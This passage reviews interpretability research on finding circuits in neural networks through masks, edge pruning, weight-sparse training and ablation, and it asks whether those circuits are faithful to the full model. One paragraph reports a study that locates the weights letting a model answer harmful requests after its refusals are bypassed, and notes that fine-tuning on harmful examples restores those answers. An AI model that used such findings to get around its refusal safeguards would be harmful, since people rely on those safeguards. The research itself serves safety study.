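An experiment on image classifiers was easier to interpret. When a mask was trained on examples without aeroplanes, the masked network lost much of its ability to recognise aeroplanes, but its accuracy on the other classes hardly changed. It tended to misclassify aeroplanes as birds or ships, which also often appear against blue backgrounds.

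### Subnetworks as probes

A probe tests whether a model's internal vectors contain some kind of information, such as each word's part of speech. Researchers usually train a small extra network to read the information out. If this network succeeds, the information may have been in the model, or the extra network may have learned the task itself.

*Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (Cao, Sanh and Rush, 2021) probes BERT, an early transformer language model, by removing parts of it instead of adding a separate model to read it. The method learns a mask over BERT's neurons and, apart from the mask, trains only an output layer. As a control, the paper repeats the test on a BERT with random weights, where a good probe should do badly.

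| Task | Mask on BERT | Extra network on BERT | Mask on random weights | Extra network on random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 93.4 | 90.3 | 71.5 | 69.2 |
| Grammatical dependencies | 86.9 | 76.7 | 39.8 | 42.8 |
| Names of people, places and organisations | 87.9 | 84.8 | 30.8 | 53.3 |

The mask was the better probe for dependencies and names. For parts of speech, it scored higher on the random model too, and its score of 71.5 there shows that a mask can succeed even when there is nothing to find. Cao and colleagues limited the mask's freedom by making it coarser. With just 72 switches, one for each of BERT's large weight matrices, the probe still did well on parts of speech and dependencies. The masks also kept more weights in BERT's lower layers for parts of speech, in higher layers for dependencies and in still higher layers for names, which agrees with earlier work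 that used ordinary probes.

Cao and colleagues trained their masks on the correct labels. A good score therefore shows that some part of BERT can label grammar, but not that BERT uses that part when it predicts missing words.

### Masks on edges

Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, came closer to the question of what the model does, because they trained masks to reproduce the full model's output probabilities instead of the right answers. They also masked edges, the connections through which one head or MLP reads another's output, so a component could stay while most of its connections went. The input to component i becomes

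$$\sum_j \big(z_{ji}\, y_j + (1 - z_{ji})\, \tilde{y}_j\big)$$

where y_j is component j's output on the real prompt and ỹ_j its output on an altered prompt, for example one with different names. An open gate (z = 1) passes on the real value, and a closed one passes on the altered value, as in activation patching.

Bhaskar and colleagues first tested the method on two tiny transformers that they had compiled from written programs, and it recovered the known circuits exactly. They then applied it to CodeLlama-13B, which has 13 billion parameters and 3.87 million edges between its components, on the task of evaluating expressions such as "(True and False) or True". When the prompt gave instructions, the mask kept 1,041 edges, and the resulting circuit scored 79.25 per cent, compared with 82 per cent for the full model. When the prompt gave worked examples, the mask kept 1,464 edges, and the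 circuit scored 87.25 per cent, compared with 89.25 per cent for the full model. The two circuits shared 653 edges, so the model probably handles the two kinds of prompt in partly the same way.

Although its score matched the full model's, the instruction circuit gave a different answer on 10 per cent of prompts. The circuits were also hard to interpret, even though they left out more than 99.9 per cent of the edges. Bhaskar and colleagues described two heads but only conjectured what the pair computes. One head attends from "and" or "or" to the token before it, and the other attends from a value back to the operator. Each edge also joins whole heads or MLPs, so the circuit doesn't explain what happens inside them.

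There was also no single right circuit. When Bhaskar and colleagues repeated the search on GPT-2 from 12 random starting points, the circuits were about equally faithful, but their edges differed. Any two circuits typically had an intersection over union of 0.5 to 0.7, which means that circuits of equal size shared roughly 67 to 82 per cent of their edges. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) extends the method to speech models, with joint masks on weights and edges.

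### Does a skill have a location?

If a small mask is enough for a skill, it is tempting to think that the skill is located in the parts it keeps. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, found reasons for doubt when they tried to cut general models down to a single skill. They didn't learn masks. To save computation in large models, they estimated the effect of deleting each part from the slope of the loss. For a single weight w, the change is about

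$$\Delta L \approx -w\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

so deleting a weight of 0.2 where the slope is −3 should raise the loss by 0.6. Unlike a learned mask, this treats each part as if everything else stayed in place.

Michaud and colleagues pruned Llama-3.2-1B, aiming to keep its ability to predict Python code. After a moderate amount of further training, models that had lost the parts with the lowest estimated effect did no better than models that had lost parts at random. In small networks trained on two families of logic puzzles, they pruned the neurons that mattered least for one family, but brief retraining could often restore some of the network's ability on the other. The degree of entanglement between the two families varied with the random initialization. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that a better pruning method might separate skills more cleanly. The retraining may also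 have erased differences between good and bad choices of what to prune.

Two 2026 studies seem to support the opposite conclusion. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) switched off random groups of attention heads and used regression to work out which heads mattered for a task. Switching off as few as five of these heads cut performance on tasks such as arithmetic by up to 60 per cent and left unrelated tasks largely unaffected.

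In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for individual weights that help a model comply with harmful requests once someone has bypassed its refusals. They scored weights by the same slope estimate, but kept its sign to find those that helped, and spared any important for harmless requests. Zeroing 0.0005 to 0.001 per cent of the weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with eight billion, sharply reduced harmful answers with limited damage elsewhere. Weights found using malware requests also mattered for hate speech and other kinds of harm. Zeroing random weights of similar size had no comparable effect.

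Both studies report that keeping only the parts they found does not preserve the ability. Bair and colleagues got poor performance from the task's heads alone, and Orgad and colleagues report that the model collapses. These parts are necessary but not sufficient, whereas an ordinary learned mask shows that the parts it keeps are sufficient but not whether they are necessary. A skill can depend on a few critical weights and still need other weights throughout the network, so the 2026 results are compatible with those of Michaud and colleagues.

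How well an ability can be separated also varies by ability and model. Orgad and colleagues could not separate factual knowledge in the same way, and they found harmful generation more separable in models with alignment training. Fine-tuning on harmful examples largely restored the harmful answers, so most of the underlying knowledge had survived.

Masking part of a network can also lower performance for reasons unrelated to the skill being tested. *Uncovering Separable and Composable Skill Mechanisms in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a head that outputs the letter A. Without that head, a model fails every multiple-choice question whose answer is A, whatever the subject.

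### One fact, several sets of parts

Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, designed the mask's objective to address several of these concerns. They looked for the heads and MLP neurons behind a single fact in a single question format, such as the capital of France in an open question. One loss term rewards selecting components whose removal destroys the answer, and another rewards selecting components that can restore it. A specificity term penalises damage to other facts and to the same fact in other formats, and a sparsity term keeps the selection small. For multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, they also pushed the model towards a wrong option, so that the mask couldn't succeed just by breaking the model's ability to answer.

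In tests of the seven-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model on countries' official languages, removing the selected parts cut accuracy on the target by 29 to 89 per cent, depending on the format. Accuracy on other facts, and on the same fact in other formats, changed by at most 8 per cent. The parts selected for different formats hardly overlapped, even when the researchers allowed overlap. Like the networks that learned addition twice, these models seem to use partly separate mechanisms for what a person would consider one piece of knowledge.

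"Sufficient" has a weaker meaning here than in the earlier studies, because the rest of the network was still running. Elhelo and colleagues replaced the country's name with a placeholder and then restored only the selected parts' activity from the original prompt, which recovered 69 to 102 per cent of the lost accuracy. They caution that the selected parts may not encode the whole fact. Removing those parts didn't erase the fact either. In a similar test on landmarks with Gemma-2-9B, removing them cut accuracy by 20 to 72 per cent when the model answered directly, but by only 12 to 30 per cent when it reasoned step by step first.

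A mask learned from one question format would not reveal any of this. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) argues more broadly that standard methods average over all of a task's examples and return one circuit, without checking whether the model handles every example the same way. If the model uses two mechanisms, the circuit may blend both.

It also matters whether a mask is trained on correct answers or on the model's own answers, because a masked model can outperform the full one. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?*, searched for up to three attention heads whose removal would improve performance on a task, then tested the effect of removing them on new examples. Arithmetic accuracy rose from 70.4 to 83.5 per cent in the small language model SmolLM3, and all 11 other combinations of model and task showed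 smaller gains. They also prove, for a simplified attention model, that training on two tasks that need opposite treatment of the same input can concentrate the conflict in particular heads, so that removing them helps one task and harms the other. A mask trained only for accuracy would tend to discard such heads, even though they help produce the full model's answers, including its mistakes.

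## Does training with few connections produce readable circuits?

Bhaskar and colleagues removed more than 99.9 per cent of the edges in CodeLlama but still could not fully explain the rest, possibly because a mask, like pruning, can only select from what training has already produced. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead limited the number of nonzero weights while training transformers, so that the models had to learn what to represent with few connections. They then looked for circuits in these models.

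### Why scarce connections might separate concepts

Suppose one unit detects that the text is inside a quotation, and five later units use this information. If the network stores it as a pattern over 100 residual channels, it needs 600 weights: 100 outgoing weights for the first unit and 100 incoming weights for each of the other five. Storing it in a single channel takes only six. A dense network gains nothing from using fewer weights, because all 600 are available anyway. When the number of nonzero weights is fixed, the other 594 can be used elsewhere to lower the loss, so training favours the single channel.

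The budget also gives individual channels a special role that they don't have in an ordinary residual stream. Rotating the vector (1, 0) by 45 degrees gives roughly (0.71, 0.71), which raises its L0, the number of nonzero entries, from 1 to 2. A rotation that makes no difference to a dense network therefore uses more of the budget in a sparse one.

Training with fewer connections should also reduce the number of misleading ones. An August 2026 article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes interference weights, which arise because a transformer writes and reads its features through a vector with too few dimensions to keep them apart. Even with a perfect list of features, someone who calculates how strongly one feeds another can find a large weight between two that never interact on real text, and may mistake it for part of the mechanism.

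A weight budget discourages spreading one concept over many channels, but two unrelated concepts can still share a channel without using extra weights. Preventing that probably requires many channels as well as few connections, so the proposal is for wide, sparse networks rather than small ones. The proposal also assumes that dense networks are tangled, which *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) disputes.

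### The training loop

Gao and colleagues start from an architecture close to GPT-2 and train it as follows:

1. Begin with random weights, almost none of them zero.
2. Take an ordinary training step, which adjusts the weights to predict the next token better.
3. In each weight matrix, keep the k entries with the largest absolute values and set the rest to zero.
4. Lower k slightly and return to step 2. Once k reaches its target, usually halfway through training, hold it there.

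Spreading the tightening over 80 per cent of training worked better for the largest, sparsest models, which end with about one nonzero weight in 1,000.

A removed connection can return. For example, if a matrix is allowed three nonzero weights and holds 0.50, −0.30, 0.02 and 0, a training step might change these to 0.49, −0.31, 0.01 and 0.03. The fourth weight is now larger than the third, so step 3 keeps the fourth and zeroes the third. Iterative magnitude pruning never restores a connection. Returning is still difficult because a removed weight starts each step at zero and must overtake the smallest surviving weight within that step. Gao and colleagues think their method could explore different arrangements of connections more efficiently.

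Training is delicate at this level of sparsity. The team left at least four nonzero weights on each neuron and attention channel, to reduce the number of neurons that stop responding to any input. They also made the training steps larger as the weights became sparser, in proportion to 1/√L0, where L0 is the number of nonzero weights. A hundredfold cut in nonzero weights therefore makes the steps ten times larger. Without this adjustment, increasing sparsity gradually brought no benefit. As an alternative to step 3, they tried using hard concrete gates to learn which weights to keep, but the loss was slightly higher at every level of sparsity.

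These models have other unusual features besides weight sparsity. At several points in each layer, the model keeps only the quarter of activations with the largest absolute values and sets the rest to zero. This mild activation sparsity improved the results, but stronger versions made them worse. The attention heads are small, with 16 channels each, which seemed to make them easier to interpret. One component is completely dense: a table that gives every token a score for each token that might follow it. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries. Its purpose is easy to explain, and it means the sparse weights don't have to store common pairs of tokens. The results below come from this whole combination of choices.

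The training text was Python code written by two OpenAI models, GPT-4-base and GPT-4o-base. Of its 35 billion tokens, 10 billion came from deliberately simple, repetitive programs and the rest was closer to ordinary code.

### How much smaller are the circuits?

The main test uses the 20 Python tasks introduced earlier. In one, the model decides from a file's name whether to open it for reading or for writing. In another, it decides whether a loop header needs "in" or a colon, depending on whether it is a "for" or a "while" loop. Each task's mask has to reach the target loss of 0.15 while keeping the same nodes for every prompt and at every position in the text. To find good settings for training the mask, Gao and colleagues ran the search 256 times for each combination of model and task.

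The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same pretraining loss. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts its training text overall, so the circuits were not smaller simply because the sparse models were less capable.

However, the comparison counts edges, which gives a sparse model a built-in advantage. Suppose a circuit has 20 nodes in one layer and 20 in the next. In a dense model, a nonzero weight joins every pair, giving 400 edges. In a sparse model, the same 40 nodes might have only 25 edges between them. That is 16 times fewer edges, but a person would still have 40 nodes to explain. The comparison for Zhang's pruned image transformers had the same problem.

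A replication that counted nodes helps to settle this. In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained sparse and dense models on simple stories and tested them on three tasks. At the same task loss, sparse models had smaller circuits for matching "he" or "she" to a name and for a simplified version of the task with Mary and John. For choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one, and the difference was smaller. Sparse training therefore seems to reduce the number of nodes too, though not on every task. Drori switched nodes off by setting them to zero instead of their average. The paper also challenges whether the circuits match what the full models do.

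### A circuit that closes quotation marks

In Python, a string that opens with a single quotation mark must close with one, and the same goes for double marks. The circuit that Gao and colleagues found for this has 12 nodes and nine edges. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes how it works:

1. The opening mark activates one residual channel if it is single and a different one if it is double.
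2. Two MLP neurons in the first layer combine these signals. One produces a "quote detector", which responds to either mark. The other produces a "quote classifier", which distinguishes the two.
3. Much later, in layer 10, an attention head uses the detector as its key and the classifier as its value. It finds the opening mark, ignores the text in between, and copies the type of mark to the final position.
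4. The copied value makes the matching closing mark more likely.

Invented numbers can illustrate the third step. An attention head divides its attention in proportion to e raised to the power of each query–key match. Suppose the match is 4 at the opening mark and 0 at each of four other tokens. The opening mark then receives e⁴/(e⁴ + 4), or 93 per cent, of the attention. If the classifier is +1 for a double mark, −1 for a single mark and 0 elsewhere, the head sends +0.93 or −0.93 to the final position, and the sign is enough for the last step.

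The query at the final position has to pick out a quotation mark, and it seems to be the same whatever the text. Gao and colleagues tested this by fixing the query at one value across all of the training text. The loss rose by 0.000026 nats per token, compared with 0.000147 when they removed the query altogether. The fixed value reproduces most of the query's effect, but about 18 per cent of the increase remains, so treating the query as constant is slightly inaccurate.

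According to OpenAI, the circuit can do the task with the rest of the model removed, and the model fails the task when only these few edges are removed. At least one of the nodes also keeps its meaning outside the task. On general Python code, the residual channel that carries the type of quotation mark is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted strings and close to zero everywhere else. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they picked this example because it was clear, and that other nodes are less clear.

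### Counting brackets and predicting mistakes

A harder task is to decide whether to close a list with one square bracket or, if the list is inside another list, two. In the sparse model's circuit, an attention step in layer 2 averages a signal from opening brackets over the preceding text and writes the result to residual channel 1249. The size of this value represents how deeply the list is nested. Attention in layer 4 uses it to write to channel 1079, which determines whether the model outputs one bracket or two.

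An average is not a count, and Gao and colleagues realised that the difference should cause particular mistakes. To see why, suppose that each opening bracket contributes 1, every other token contributes 0, and the model closes two brackets whenever the average is above 0.15. These numbers are made up, but they fail in the same ways as the real circuit:

| Text so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Model closes | Correct? |
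|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | One | Yes |
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two | Yes |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | One | No |
| Flat list after a comment with three stray brackets | 4 | 20 | 0.20 | Two | No |

Both mistakes appeared in the full, unmasked model. A misleading comment in the code made the model close two brackets after a flat list. Very long nested lists made it close only one bracket, and the errors varied with the value in channel 1249.

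The explanation predicted errors on unusual inputs, and those predictions could have failed. This is better evidence than showing that the circuit is sufficient, since it is easy to find a circuit that fits the examples used to search for it. The attack with long lists also worked on dense models of similar ability, which suggests that dense models may count brackets in the same way. But this also makes the prediction a little less impressive, because if many transformers make this mistake, a person who knew how attention works might have guessed it without finding the circuit.

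The short description omits attention in layer 3, which also writes to channel 1249. Gao and colleagues concluded that it mostly amplifies the signal from layer 2. Replacing its contribution with a simple linear function of the layer 2 signal raised the loss on general text by 0.0007 nats per token, while deleting the contribution raised it by 0.004. They then simplified the circuit by removing the layer 3 step and scaling up the layer 2 signal to compensate. They warn that such rescaling can hide superposition if researchers use it freely, and say they used it only where a step was redundant.

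They also traced how a model tracks whether a variable called "current" holds a set or a string. When the code first assigns the variable, a head in layer 4 copies the variable's name onto the token for its value, such as "set()". When the name appears again, a head in layer 6 matches it to that token and copies the type from there.

These small circuits are connected to the rest of the model. The bracket circuit uses six channels, which have 283 edges to other parts of the network. The simplified description leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 MLP neurons, which add another 1,217 edges. The circuit for variable types uses seven attention channels, with 100 edges to the rest of the network. Someone who started from one of these channels with no particular task in mind would not know which connections to follow. Gao and colleagues say that both circuits would be difficult to trace without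 data from the task. The models are readable in the sense that people can answer a specific question about them, but people are still far from being able to read a whole model.

OpenAI's *Sparse Model from Gao et al. 2025* is a public release of the model behind the bracket and variable examples, so other researchers can check these circuits. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* tests the weights of a model from the same work one at a time.

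### Trading capability for smaller circuits

Gao and colleagues plotted each model's pretraining loss against its average circuit size, where lower is better for both. They use the term "capability–interpretability frontier" for the set of models that no other model beats on one measure without doing worse on the other.

Making the weights sparser while holding model size fixed shrinks the circuits but worsens text prediction, moving the model along the frontier between circuit size and loss. Making the model wider while holding the number of nonzero weights fixed shifts the frontier, improving both circuit size and loss.

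The second result may seem odd, because the wider model has no more nonzero weights than before and all the additional entries are zeros. What it has gained is more places to put the nonzero ones. The number of ways to place k nonzero weights in N positions is

$$\binom{N}{k} = \frac{N!}{k!\,(N-k)!}$$

A dense matrix with 1,000 weights has only one arrangement, since every position is full. But 1,000 nonzero weights can be arranged in about 2^4,700 ways in a 100 by 100 matrix, and in about 2^11,400 ways in a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix. Their positions therefore carry about 4.7 bits of information per nonzero weight in the smaller matrix and 11.4 bits in the larger one, in addition to the weights' values.

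Every arrangement in the small matrix is also possible in the large one, with the extra rows and columns left empty. The best wide network should therefore do at least as well as the best narrow one, although training might not find it. The counts exaggerate the gain, because swapping two hidden units along with all their connections gives a different arrangement that computes the same function, and wide networks have far more of these duplicates.

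Counting arrangements explains why the loss can fall, but not why the circuits get smaller. The number of connections per unit helps explain that. A thousand weights spread over 100 units give each unit ten incoming connections on average, while the same weights spread over 1,000 units give each unit only one. A wider network also has more channels, so unrelated concepts are less likely to share one. Both effects are consistent with the argument for making sparse networks wide, but Gao and colleagues did not show how much each contributes.

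Training models on more text lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger. Unlike widening the models, it did not improve the frontier between loss and circuit size.

### Few connections or few active units?

Limiting connections may not be necessary to give each unit one meaning. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, left the weights dense and limited how many MLP neurons could be active at once. They trained five-layer models with a 256-channel residual stream on short children's stories. After ReLU, each MLP layer keeps only its K most active neurons and sets the others to zero. The main model has 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer and allows eight to be active for any token.

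One test of the neurons used a language model. The language model described each neuron from the passages that activated it most, then used the description to predict which of 20 new passages would activate that neuron. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. The average score over 100 neurons was 86.6 per cent for the sparse model, compared with 66.7 per cent for a dense model of the same width and 60.5 per cent for a narrower dense model with the same loss. Since the dense model of the same width scored much lower, most of the improvement came from limiting how many neurons were active.

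Width was useful for another reason. Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models with different widths and limits, and fitted the loss with

$$L(M, K) = 1.696 \times M^{-0.038} \times K^{-0.015}$$

where M is the number of MLP neurons per layer divided by 256. Reducing K from 64 to 8 raises the predicted loss by about 3 per cent. Making the MLP layers about 2.3 times wider cancels this out. As with sparse weights, extra width pays for a restriction that makes the model easier to interpret. All 35 models used the same random seed and the same simple stories, so the exact exponents may not carry over to other models.

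The circuits were small too. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model predicted "eat" with 98 per cent probability, and 11 neurons were enough to preserve 95 per cent of that probability. In 14 of 15 other examples, 50 or fewer neurons were enough, and the median circuit had 12. But each of these circuits explains one prediction on one prompt, while a circuit of Gao and colleagues has to work for a whole task. The neurons also remain densely connected. Each has 256 incoming and 256 outgoing weights, so 12 neurons have 6,144 weights in total, while the quotation circuit has nine edges.

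Limiting the number of active neurons makes it easier to say what a neuron means, while limiting the number of nonzero weights makes it easier to see how one node affects another. The two approaches may work best together. Gao and colleagues found that weight sparsity let them keep more activations nonzero before units began to mix unrelated concepts.

### Why sparse models are so expensive

A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of comparable ability, both to train and to run. Part of the reason is that graphics processors have circuits designed to multiply matrices in large, regular blocks, and nonzero weights scattered irregularly through a matrix don't fit into such blocks. On Nvidia's H100 chip, these circuits perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip.

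When fewer than 1 per cent of the weights are nonzero, software that skips the zeros can be faster even though it uses the chip's slower circuits. Gao and colleagues could not use it for training without further research. A 2,048 by 2,048 matrix with one nonzero weight in 1,000 has about 4,200 nonzero weights, but the training loop still calculates an update for all 4.2 million positions, because any zero weight might need to become nonzero again. The optimiser also stores running averages for every position. The process needs still more computation because it starts with a dense network and reduces the number of nonzero weights slowly, and because many neurons stop responding during training.

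Gao and colleagues think better software could make sparse models considerably more efficient. They don't expect them to match dense models, because even a chip designed for sparse models would need extra space for wiring to move each weight separately. They doubt anyone will ever train a frontier model this way, and have begun testing whether sparse models can help explain existing dense ones.

### What remains hard to read

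Larger models are costly, and Gao and colleagues also had difficulty keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A year after they published these results, Barez and colleagues still listed unstable training and scalability as the main limitations of the approach.

Even in the small models, some nodes are polysemantic. On more complicated tasks, a concept often remains spread over a few nodes that also do other things, though less than in dense models. Making the models wider might help, since they have thousands of channels, whereas the largest sparse autoencoders have millions of features. But a small amount of superposition may be useful, in which case a wider network might still have some.

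It is also unclear whether smaller circuits are always easier to understand. Gao and colleagues tried replacing each node's activity with one of just two values. If the circuit still works, we only have to explain when each node is on, not how strongly. Wider models generally did better on this test, and they also had smaller circuits. But with the total number of weights held fixed, models with more nonzero weights did better even though their circuits were larger. A network with very few nonzero weights may have to pack more information into the exact value of each node. The results were noisy, and some nodes that failed the test were still easy to describe. For example, one node in the bracket task had three settings, for outside a list, inside one list and inside two.

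All the worked examples are also very simple. When Gao and colleagues announced their results, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method could scale to the circuits behind a model's high-level goals and principles, which presumably involve far more than a few neurons and attention channels. Gao and colleagues don't have a solution yet. They expect circuits for complex behaviour in more capable models to be extremely large, even on optimistic assumptions, and suggest that people may need automated tools to understand them. They hope eventually to produce a fully interpreted model about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. They also accept that more capable models may do some things in ways that have no simple description, and making the weights sparse would not change that.

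## Do the circuits found by masks match what the whole network does?

Training a network with few connections produces small circuits, and people can describe at least some of them. But searching for a circuit is also a kind of training, since it adjusts a mask until the masked network does the task. The search might therefore build a mechanism that the full network doesn't use. Experiments on untrained networks are the strongest reason to take this possibility seriously.

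### Masks on untrained networks

A network with random weights sorts images into ten classes no better than guessing, which is right 10 per cent of the time. Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019), in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, froze such networks and trained only a mask over their weights. One masked network recognised 95.3 per cent of handwritten digits. The results improved further when they gave every weight in a layer the same size, keeping only its random sign, and scaled up the surviving weights to compensate for the missing ones.

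| Network | Mask on random weights | Same, with both adjustments | Trained weights, no mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95.3% | 98.0% | 97.7% |
| Small photographs, 2 convolutional layers | 64.4% | 66.0% | 69.2% |
| Small photographs, 4 convolutional layers | 65.4% | 72.5% | 75.4% |
| Small photographs, 6 convolutional layers | 65.3% | 76.5% | 78.3% |

*What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues, 2019) did the same on ImageNet, keeping the 30 per cent of weights with the highest learned scores in each layer. In a wide ResNet-50 whose weights had random signs, the mask kept 20.6 million weights. The masked network reached 73.3 per cent accuracy, the same as a trained ResNet-34 with 21.8 million weights, but training the wide network normally gives 78.1 per cent.

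Their explanation is that a large network contains so many subnetworks that some are bound to be good. If q is the chance that any one subnetwork happens to work, and S is the number of subnetworks, then

$$P(\text{none works}) = (1-q)^S$$

With q at one in a million and S at ten million, this probability is only about 0.00005. The formula is only a rough guide because it ignores that subnetworks share weights. But S grows very quickly with width, and Ramanujan and colleagues found that widening a network improved the masked version even when they kept the number of surviving weights fixed.

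This work is sometimes confused with the lottery ticket hypothesis. Frankle and Carbin's winning tickets also start as random weights under a mask, but the surviving weights are then trained. The experiments above leave the weights random, so everything the network has learned is in the mask. Finding a subnetwork that performs a task therefore doesn't show that training put it there.

The masks in these experiments had far more freedom than the ones researchers use to find small circuits. Specifying which 30 per cent of 69 million weights to keep takes about 60 million bits, while specifying 30 nodes out of 10,000 takes about 290. A mask that keeps 30 nodes could not store an image classifier, but a few hundred bits might be enough to connect existing parts of the trained model in a new way. Most circuit tasks are a choice between two words, and the model has already learned a great deal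 that the mask can use.

### Circuits that the model does not use

Drori's replication on weight-sparse models suggests that this happens. The circuits were small and looked interpretable, so Drori tried to find out whether the full models worked the same way.

Drori took the task of matching "he" or "she" to a name and changed the correct answers to nonsense, so that the model had to output "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The model had no reason to learn this rule from its training text. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave the required word a typical probability above 95 per cent. The real task needed only about 10 nodes. This difference is somewhat reassuring, but researchers usually don't know in advance how many nodes a real circuit should have, so they couldn't tell from its size that the nonsense circuit was spurious.

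A circuit for the real pronoun task was also misleading, because it left out the step in which the full model finds the name. All of the circuit's attention nodes were in one head, which in the full model attends strongly from the last word to the name. In the circuit, this head attended equally to every word, because pruning had removed all the nodes that determine where it attends. The circuit still worked because the values it kept were large on names and close to zero elsewhere. For example, if one of five tokens is a name with a value of +1 or −1, averaging gives +0.2 or −0.2, and the sign is enough to choose the pronoun.

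Some nodes played different roles in the circuit and in the full model. One was negative on women's names in the circuit but positive on men's names in the full model. Another seemed to detect questions in the circuit, but in the full model its value at the end of a sentence didn't predict whether the sentence was a question. A node's activity depends on its inputs, so removing other nodes can change what it represents. It is therefore important to check each node in the full model, as Gao and colleagues did for the channel that tracks the type of quotation mark.

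The most worrying result came from prompts such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which the model should continue with "him" to match Leo. Every prompt Drori used for pruning had one man's name and one woman's, so matching the first name's gender and choosing the opposite of the second's both gave the right pronoun. If the second name were Peter instead of Mia, only the first rule would give "him".

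The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.89 when the names had opposite genders and 0.81 when they had the same gender, so it can't mainly have been using the second rule. Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different random starts, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun a probability close to zero when the genders matched. Someone who ran the pruning only once could easily have concluded, wrongly, that the full model would fail in those cases.

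Other ways of simplifying a model have the same problem. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues trained two-layer transformers to match nested brackets, then compressed the vectors that determine where the second layer attends (*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, 2023). With only four dimensions, the compressed version reproduced nearly all of the original model's predictions on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns, the original model was still almost perfect, but the compressed version often disagreed with it.

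A simplified model can also outperform the original. When Friedman and colleagues instead made the second layer put all its attention on the single best match, the simplified model did slightly better than the original on brackets nested more deeply than any in training, so anyone relying on it would have overestimated the original. They also found gaps between simplified and original models trained on Java and tested on other programming languages. These gaps seemed to be largest where a prediction depended on precise use of one feature, as in matching brackets.

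### What should replace a missing node?

Drori set the nodes left out of a circuit to zero, while Gao and colleagues fixed them at their average values, so Drori's results don't automatically apply to the original circuits. Drori chose zero because it usually gave smaller circuits at the same loss. With averages, the circuit for matching a pronoun to a name had around 100 nodes. But Drori later wrote that averages might have given more faithful circuits, so choosing the method that gives the smallest circuits can mean choosing a less faithful one.

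Suppose a node outputs 9 on half of all texts and 11 on the other half. Setting its output to zero gives later units a value they never normally receive. Replacing it with the average, 10, gives them a value closer to normal, but one that also never occurs. Resampling instead uses the node's value on another randomly chosen text, so later units receive 9 or 11, but the value carries no information about the current text.

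Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* argues that resampling best matches what researchers usually mean when they call a node irrelevant. They mean that the node carries no information relevant to the task, although later units may still depend on its usual range of values. They rarely mean that the model would work equally well if the node didn't exist.

*Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) warns that replacing missing values with zeros or averages may let pruning learn a new solution, as masks on random networks do. Its method instead takes these values from an altered prompt that favours a wrong answer, for example one with the gender of the pronouns reversed. A circuit then has to overcome misleading information from the rest of the model. This test is harder to pass by accident, but it can't detect a step that works the same way on both prompts, a weakness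 that Gao and colleagues also found in activation patching.

The choice of intervention can even reverse the result. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding and testing circuits, includes a circuit for refusing requests. This circuit recovered 85 per cent of the gap in refusal under soft patching with values from a counterfactual prompt, but it pushed the model towards complying under hard ablation.

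Layer normalisation can also make a pruned circuit look misleadingly small. It rescales a transformer's residual stream to a standard size before later components use it. Suppose ten nodes each add 1 in the direction of the right answer, and the whole vector has a size of 20. After rescaling, the signal is 10/20 = 0.5. If pruning keeps only one of the ten nodes but shrinks the whole vector to a size of 2, the signal is still 1/2 = 0.5. The circuit seems to need just one node because normalisation has made up for the loss of the other nine. Scaling up the surviving weights helped the masks on random networks in a similar way.

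Drori closed this loophole by rescaling the circuit by the same factor as the full model, which in this example would reduce the signal to 1/20 = 0.05. This made the circuits much larger. On the task with two names, circuits from the larger model then generalised better, but those from the smaller model generalised worse. Gao and colleagues also adjusted the scale and offset of each circuit's final output scores after pruning, and said they weren't sure this was justified in general.

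### Tests that are harder to pass by accident

Gao and colleagues mainly reply that their circuits are necessary as well as sufficient. Removing a circuit's few nodes and leaving everything else in place severely damages performance on the task. This would be surprising if the mechanism were merely created by the masking, so the test is good evidence that the nodes matter, but it doesn't establish how they work. For example, removing the attention head in Drori's pronoun circuit might well damage the full model's performance, even though the circuit omits how that head finds the name.

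The size of these effects also depends on what counts as zero performance. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) measures scores relative to a model with every node ablated:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{nothing})}$$

If the full model is right 90 per cent of the time, the circuit 81 per cent and the fully ablated model 50 per cent, faithfulness is (81 − 50)/(90 − 50), or about 0.78. Dividing 81 by 90 would overstate it as 0.9.

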